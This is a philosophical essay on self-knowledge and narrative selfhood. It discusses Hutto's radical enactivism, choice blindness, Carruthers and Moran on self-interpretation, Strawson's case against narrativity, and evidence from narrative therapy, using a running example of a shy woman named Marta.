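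These experiments don't show that people are ignorant of what they currently think. A man holding a photograph may know that he finds the face attractive while being wrong about which face he picked. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about their current feelings, plans and evaluations, but doubted how well people know the causes of their behaviour.

### When the words are new

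For radical enactivists, a self-explanation poses a difficulty even when the speaker is sincere and has not been tricked. Suppose Marta has crossed the road for years whenever she sees a certain neighbour. A friend asks why, and after some thought she says, "I think he looks down on me." On Hutto's account, her avoidance may be a contentless attitude directed at the neighbour. If so, she had no earlier thought about being looked down on to report, and she has described her attitude in terms that were never part of it.

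That alone doesn't make her description false, since a sentence about rain can be true although rain has no content. Marta can likewise be right that she avoids the neighbour and not his dog, and her friend could check by watching what she does when the neighbour is out without the dog.

But when Marta says "I think he looks down on me", she does more than report that she avoids him. She attributes to herself a thought with a particular content, and Hutto's argument about the barking dog seems to apply. Nothing in a contentless attitude could make "he looks down on me" a better description than "he makes me feel small". Marta might stop crossing the road if the neighbour praised her warmly, but that would fit both descriptions.

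Hutto could treat Marta's sentence as a gloss in Egan's sense, a useful way of describing a pattern of avoidance. Some glosses would still be wrong. If she said she crossed the road for the exercise, her friend could point out that she does it only when the neighbour is there. But where two glosses lead us to expect the same behaviour, no further fact would decide between them. Hutto could also say that Marta forms a new belief as she speaks, which really has the content she gives it. Then she is right about what she believes now, but she hasn't discovered what has been making her cross the road for years.

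### Interpreting oneself or making up one's mind

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that we know our own attitudes by interpreting ourselves, with the same ability we use to understand others. He thinks this ability has no direct access to judgements or decisions. It works from what we can sense, which in our own case includes inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. Marta hears herself think "he looks down on me", notices that she tenses up, and concludes that she believes he looks down on her. She interprets herself so quickly that she doesn't notice doing it.

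Carruthers's interpretive account explains invented reasons very well. A man who finds himself holding a photograph takes this as evidence that he chose it, and he has no inner record of his decision that would correct him. But Carruthers assumes that there are contentful attitudes behind the evidence, which an interpretation can get right or wrong. Hutto reports that Carruthers even denies that spoken judgements are real propositional attitudes, because he thinks the actual thinking happens elsewhere. REC takes the opposite view, and Hutto replies that our best evidence for propositional attitudes comes from what people say and how they reason in words over time.

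In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran objects to treating oneself only as something to interpret. He builds on Gareth Evans's remark that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than examine your own mind, just as you would if asked whether there *will* be one. For Moran, you know what you believe here because you have made up your mind about it. You can then avow the belief, and you are answerable for it.

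Moran's account fits Marta's remark about the bus, because she can answer the question of what she thinks by considering the time and the timetable. The account also fits REC's idea that people learn contentful thinking by making claims and answering for them. A small child can presumably make up her mind about where the biscuits are, but to say "I think they're in the cupboard" she must also learn to mark the claim as her own.

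But people can't settle everything they feel by making up their minds. Moran discusses someone who learns in therapy that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She may accept this on the evidence and still be unable to avow it, since she doesn't think the parent did anything wrong. She knows about her anger much as her therapist does, by interpretation.

Hutto's distinction suggests where each account applies. If contentless attitudes don't respond directly to reasons, people can't settle them by deliberating and have to learn about them from their own behaviour and from other people. They could then know their contentful beliefs by making up their minds, as Moran says. The combination is attractive, but it doesn't require REC, because the anger in Moran's example resists deliberation even though it seems to be about having been abandoned, which looks like content.

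Choice blindness complicates Moran's account without refuting it. Making up one's mind about a face settles what one thinks of it now, not why one picked it a minute ago. But the two can affect each other. In later experiments, Johansson and his colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to a political survey and found that their attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and some of these shifts were still detectable a week later. The shift was larger when participants had explained the answers they thought they had given. Some explanations that were false when participants gave them were therefore closer to the truth a week later.

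## Does telling one's story describe the self, shape it or create it?

Giving an account of oneself can apparently make that account truer, as in Strandberg's political survey. Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Telling the story of one's life may only describe a self that was already there, or it may change that self. Some philosophers think there is no self until people tell stories. They don't all mean the same thing by "self", and creatures that tell no stories also keep track of themselves in some way.

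### Before there are stories

A man reaching for a jar on a high shelf shifts his weight before he lifts his arm, so he doesn't lose his balance. Newborns also respond differently to their own bodies and to other people's. In 1997 Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported that babies less than a day old turned towards a touch on the cheek more often when it came from an experimenter's finger than when it came from their own hand.

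Some phenomenologists think that a simple kind of self is present even at this stage. Someone with toothache feels the pain as their own without having to work out whose it is. Zahavi, in *Self and other*, argues that all conscious experience is first-personal in this way, an idea he finds in Husserl, Sartre and Merleau-Ponty. This "minimal self" has no character, values or past. Rousse (2019) explains that Zahavi calls it merely "formal" because it is only the fact that my experience is present to me as mine. Zahavi accepts that stories help to make us who we are in a richer sense, and objects only to the claim that the self is nothing but a narrative construction.

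Radical enactivists try to do without even the minimal self. Hutto and Ilundáin-Agurruza (2020), in *Selfless Activity and Experience*, accept that newborns keep track of their limbs and movements, but deny that this requires any awareness of their experiences as their own. They also reject the general argument that there can be no experience without such awareness. In their view, a child first gets an explicit sense of herself when, with other people's support, she can take part in narrative practices that teach her what it is to be someone who persists over time.

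Rochat and Hespos's result doesn't favour either side. When a baby touches her own cheek, she feels the touch in both her hand and her cheek, and her nervous system could respond to this double touch whether or not anything feels like *hers*. The two sides may also be closer than they appear. Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, describes the sense of ownership as implicit in experience and bodily action, not as an extra feeling alongside them. Hutto and Ilundáin-Agurruza could agree that a baby feels only her own toothache, and still ask what the word "self" adds. Millière, in *The varieties of selflessness*, warns that such disputes are likely to remain merely verbal until people specify what they mean by self-consciousness. He distinguishes six things they might mean and argues that consciousness can lack any one of them.

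REC conflicts more clearly with the view of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Being No One* (2003), he argues that there are no selves, only self-models. On his account, a person's brain represents the whole organism, including its posture, feelings and thoughts. She doesn't notice that this representation is a model, so she seems to be directly in touch with a self. Suppose a woman who has lost an arm still feels her missing hand clench. On Metzinger's theory, her self-model is inaccurate because it still includes the arm.

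REC can't describe her basic experience that way. Hutto and Myin can say that her brain goes on regulating a body with two arms, and that some of this regulation now fails. On their view, an explicit self-model, an account of herself that could be true or false, comes only with language. The woman has one when she says, correctly, that her arm is gone although she can still feel it. But it is very natural to say that the feeling itself also misrepresents her body, which raises the same difficulty for REC as the Müller-Lyer illusion.

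### A fiction, a person or a product

In *Embodied Narratives*, Menary calls Daniel Dennett perhaps the most famous defender of the view that narrative constructs the self. Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity can be used to predict when the chair will tip over, but it is not a physical part of the chair and may lie in the empty air beneath the seat. Similarly, he thinks the self is an abstract point around which a person's stories revolve. He describes people as "virtuoso novelists" who try to make all their behaviour fit a single good story, with the self as its main fictional character.

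Marya Schechtman also thinks that narrative creates the self, but she doesn't think the result is a fiction. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she separates two questions about identity. A court may ask whether the man in the dock is the same person who robbed a bank thirty years ago. His daughter, who knows he is the same man, may still wonder who he really is. Schechtman's theory is concerned with the daughter's question. On her theory, a trait, action or experience belongs to someone because it has a place in his self-narrative. He can't simply make the narrative up, because Schechtman requires it to fit the basic facts.

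Hutto once came fairly close to these views. In *The story of the self*, Hutto (1997) made a provisional case that selves might be a "product" of narrative practices, as part of a debate between those who think selves exist before language and those who think linguistic practices form them. In *Narrative self-shaping*, Hutto (2016) is more cautious, arguing that anyone who reflects on herself can't entirely avoid shaping herself, and that stories are one way of doing it. He rejects what he calls strong narrativism, the view that nobody can experience herself as a self without narrative.

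The cautious version fits REC much better. If infants and animals have experiences but no contentful thoughts, their experience can't depend on stories.

### Strawson's dilemma

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who naturally think of the self they are now as something that existed in the more distant past and will exist in the future, from "Episodic" people like him, who don't. He remembers falling out of a boat and can still picture the water rushing up. He knows that he is the human being who fell in, but when he thinks of himself as an inner self, he has no sense that this self was there. He insists that being Episodic has nothing to do with having a bad memory. The past can shape someone without her recalling it, as years of practice shape how a musician plays.

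Strawson reports that he has "absolutely no sense" of his life as a narrative. He therefore rejects the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they need to do so to live well. A Diachronic person may feel that she has always been the same self but see no pattern in what has happened to her. To be "Narrative" in Strawson's sense, she must also look for some larger form in her life, and perhaps think of it as a particular kind of story, such as a quest.

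Anyone who says that all self-experience is narrative now faces a dilemma. If "narrative" has this demanding sense, the claim is false of Strawson and people like him. Its defenders can weaken the sense until everyone qualifies, but then even making coffee counts, since it requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order, and the claim becomes true but trivial. Jongepier, in *Towards a constitutive account of implicit narrativity*, calls this a choice between chauvinism and triviality.

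The first half of the dilemma depends heavily on what Strawson says about himself. Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, complains that philosophers have accepted this report far too easily. Strawson cites no psychological studies, and his list of other Episodics is mostly dead writers who can't confirm it. Taylor also points to people who do seem to lose the sense of their lives as a connected story. Some soldiers can't put a traumatic event in order just after it happens, and the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs describes borderline personality disorder as a fragmentation of the narrative self. These people often have trouble making decisions or feel that their lives are empty. Taylor concludes that Strawson needs to show that someone can be Episodic and healthy.

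That is a reasonable demand if Strawson wants to speak for a large share of humanity, but a single healthy exception would refute the claim that self-experience *must* be narrative. Schechtman herself has called Strawson's report "completely plausible". The clinical cases are also less relevant than they look, because a person who has lost her story through trauma has lost much else too. Her distress is weak evidence about someone who never had a story and never missed it.

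Hutto and Ilundáin-Agurruza hold that people first grasp what it is to persist over time by taking part in narrative practices. This claim about child development could be true even if Strawson is right that he doesn't experience his own life as a story. He may have gained this understanding as a child by talking with adults about what he had done, just as adults who don't picture blocks when they add may have learned arithmetic with them.

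### Are there stories that nobody tells?

Schechtman and Anthony Rudd try to escape the dilemma by arguing that most self-narratives are implicit. Miyahara and Tanaka (2023), in *Narrative self-constitution as embodied practice*, discuss a woman who grew up in poverty and still feels financially insecure although she is now fairly well off. The feeling influences many of her decisions, but she may never have described herself as insecure. Schechtman would say that an implicit narrative organises her experience and actions. That would explain why her behaviour forms a pattern before she puts it into words. It would also mean that Strawson could have a narrative without being aware of it.

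Hutto replies that nobody has said in any detail what this implicit narrating consists in, so we have no reason to believe that it happens. Hutto, Brancazio and Aubourg (2017), in *Narrative practices in medicine and therapy*, add that radical enactivists can't accept the idea, because they don't think that someone making coffee represents the sequence of steps. This second argument will persuade only readers who already accept REC. But even someone who thinks the brain is full of representations can doubt that they take the form of stories, since the place-cell sequences in a resting rat are ordered without being a story about the rat.

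Rudd (2016), in *"Strong" narrativity*, defends implicit narrative, denies that people could shape themselves in the light of their values without narrative, and thinks Hutto's modest view has its own difficulties. His position is appealing because someone who wants to become more patient has to consider how she has behaved and how she would like to behave, so she is already thinking about her past and future. But she might think only that she was rude yesterday and should apologise today. If that counts as a narrative, the claim again risks becoming trivial. Jongepier, who is more sympathetic to implicit narratives than Hutto is, also concludes that the usual appeal to them doesn't avoid the dilemma, and proposes a different account.

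Miyahara and Tanaka explain the woman's insecurity by her habits. As a child she had to be careful with money, and this carefulness became part of how she sees things, so an ordinary bill still looks like a threat. They don't mean that she reacts mechanically. Someone who habitually takes off her shoes at the door does it differently when she is carrying shopping or wearing boots, usually without deliberating. The woman can later tell a story about her insecurity, but that doesn't mean the insecurity was a story all along. They compare this to a sculptor carving a statue out of a rock that had no statue in it before.

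Habits seem to explain the pattern in a person's behaviour better than implicit narrative does, because we know that people have habits and don't need to assume a hidden narrator as well. Habits also help to explain why people don't invent their self-descriptions from nothing. A man who overpacks for every trip and overstocks his fridge may conclude that he is an anxious person. His habits make this conclusion likely, but he could instead decide that he is a generous host who likes to be prepared.

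Telling stories about oneself is partly a habit too. Miyahara and Tanaka describe a couple who walk into a park and start talking about an earlier visit, before they had a child. Miyahara and Tanaka suggest that people are most likely to reminisce when a situation is partly familiar and partly new. In a completely familiar place there is nothing to remark on, and in a completely strange one people are too busy working out what to do.

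### How a story could change the person who tells it

Marta, who left the party early and crosses the road to avoid her neighbour, might say of herself, "I'm hopeless with people." This description fits some of what she does, and it also affects what she does next. When a colleague mentions a quiz night, Marta doesn't consider going. After a few refusals the colleague stops asking, and Marta's description of herself becomes more accurate than it was.

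Suppose a friend then reminds Marta that she visited her aunt in hospital every Sunday for a year, and that the woman in the next bed looked forward to seeing her. Marta starts to say that she is bad in crowds but good with one person at a time.

Telling her story may change what Marta notices. A new colleague has been eating lunch alone all week. When Marta thought she was hopeless with people, this seemed to have nothing to do with her, but now it looks like something she could help with. Hutto and colleagues propose, in what they admit is only a sketch, that how we think about and describe things can directly influence which affordances we perceive. This is plausible in Marta's case because thinking about the hospital visits directs her attention to people who are on their own.

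The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when people say what they think or want, they both report on themselves and take on a responsibility to act in ways that fit what they have said. Marta's new description of herself seems to commit her in the same way. If she says she is good with one person at a time and then avoids seeing anyone one-on-one for a month, she will have to explain herself or take it back.

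Other people can hold Marta to it. Her friend may ask whether she has spoken to the new colleague yet. Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this kind of influence "mindshaping". He argues that people understand one another as well as they do partly because they teach, imitate and correct one another until they become easier to predict. On this view, what people say about themselves partly regulates their behaviour. Marta's friend now knows what to expect of her, and Marta is aware of that expectation.

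If Marta has lunch with the colleague a few times, starting a conversation may become a habit. Her new view of herself changes her reluctance only by getting her to practise, which fits Hutto's view that argument doesn't directly change contentless attitudes. The habit will then give her something new to say about herself. Miyahara and Tanaka cite Roy Dings, who describes how bodily habits and stories influence each other in this way and calls the influence of stories on habits "narrative self-programming".

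Marta's new account described her, because the hospital visits happened, and it later shaped her. It didn't create her, since she was already visiting the aunt before anyone interpreted the visits. At most it created her new conception of herself, which is roughly what Hutto's modest view allows.

It is less clear that she needed a *story*. She could have resolved to have lunch with one colleague a week and told her friend about it. That would also have given her an option, a commitment and a friend who would ask how it was going. The story adds evidence from her own past that the plan suits her. Researchers could test whether this evidence matters by asking two groups of shy people to make such a resolution, and asking one of the groups to also describe times when they had done something similar. They should count the lunches rather than rely on self-reports, because people who have just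 told an encouraging story about themselves may also report their behaviour more generously.

### Evidence from therapy

Michael White and David Epston built a form of therapy around such changes in the early 1990s. In *Re-Authoring Conversations*, White observes that people who consult therapists link the events of their lives into sequences with a theme, often one of loss, failure or hopelessness. They may have concluded that they are "a loser" or deserve to be unhappy (Carey and Russell, *Re-Authoring*, 2003). A narrative therapist helps the client to find events that her usual story leaves out, as Marta's friend did. The therapist also encourages her to talk about the problem as something separate from herself. Instead of saying "I'm a nervous wreck", she might talk about how worry has been keeping her at home.

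Many therapists look for the cause of a problem in a person's past, so it may seem odd that a new story could help without identifying that cause. A strong narrativist would say that the story constitutes the self, so changing the story changes the self. Hutto and colleagues prefer the more modest answer that a new story changes which possibilities for action the client sees. Hutto and Gallagher (2017), in *Re-authoring narrative therapy*, support using narrative therapy's methods to manage one's own well-being, but think its theory needs a philosophical update.

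People do seem to improve after narrative therapy. Lynette Vromans and Robert Schweitzer (2011) gave 47 adults with major depression eight sessions of it, and 74 per cent of them improved by more than measurement error could explain. However, the study had no untreated group, and depression often lifts without treatment. The result also doesn't show that the new stories helped, even if the therapy did.

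In *Living into the story* (2012), Jonathan Adler studied the personal narratives of 47 adults in psychotherapy. They wrote narratives before therapy began and after every session, over 12 assessment points, and completed a measure of mental health each time. Adler's team coded the nearly 600 narratives for coherence and for agency, roughly how far the narrator has control over her own life. Agency increased over the course of therapy, and the people whose stories gained more of it also had greater improvements in mental health. The increase in agency came before the improvement in mental health.

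We would expect this order if telling a different story helped people to recover, and it is unlikely that they wrote more confident stories because they already felt better. But something else could have caused both changes. A good relationship with a therapist, or a new job, might affect someone's writing one week and her mood a few weeks later. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change how people tell their stories while keeping the rest of their treatment the same.

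Coherence did not increase, which fits poorly with the view that stories help us mainly by unifying our lives. But a few months may be too short to see such a change, and the much longer New Zealand experiment on reminiscing did find a benefit for coherence.

### False stories and other people's stories

If a story can change someone, a false one can do harm. Strawson thinks almost everyone who sees life as a story revises the facts without realising it. People don't always do this to flatter themselves. Some forget the good things they have done, and others have a poor memory and a strong wish for a coherent story. He gives the example of John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Recordings of the conversations later confirmed Dean's account of each person's basic position, but not his memory of what people said on particular occasions.

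A story like Dean's, wrong in its details but right in outline, may still be a good guide to what to do. Being wrong about causes is more dangerous. A man who lost his job because his factory closed might feel better if he learned to describe the loss as his own decision to move on. His story would contain more agency, which went with better mental health in Adler's study, but it would not help him choose a safer employer. Hutto and colleagues quote a description of therapies like White's as "constructing a future trajectory rather than achieving past accuracy", but this example shows why accuracy about the past can matter for the future.

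People also adopt stories from those around them. Bollier (2023), in *Master Narratives, Self-Simulation, and the Healing of the Self*, describes a stay-at-home father who is ashamed because he has absorbed the idea that a man should earn the family's living. The mechanisms that were helpful to Marta work against him. He may not notice how good he is at looking after his children, and his friends reinforce that idea by asking when he is going back to work. Someone can also exploit these mechanisms deliberately. If a man tells his partner for years that she remembers every quarrel wrongly, she may eventually accept his account of what happened and of what sort of person she is.

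Well-meaning listeners can get a story wrong too. Rita Charon, the doctor who founded the narrative medicine movement in the United States, once impatiently signed a disability form for a patient who had stopped her on her way to a meeting. Afterwards she felt guilty, tried to imagine the patient's reasons, and made up a story in which the young woman wanted the money to become a model. When Charon asked, she learned that her patient was trying to escape sexual abuse. Hutto and colleagues use the case to support Hutto's advice to ask people for their reasons instead of guessing. A therapist who suggests a new story to a client has the same reason to ask whether it is true.

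Strawson also worries that therapists who assume everyone needs a life story may distress people who don't think of their lives that way. On Hutto's modest view, therapists have no reason to insist on one. Marta could simply have resolved to start having lunch with her colleague, and the lunches would have changed her habits just the same.
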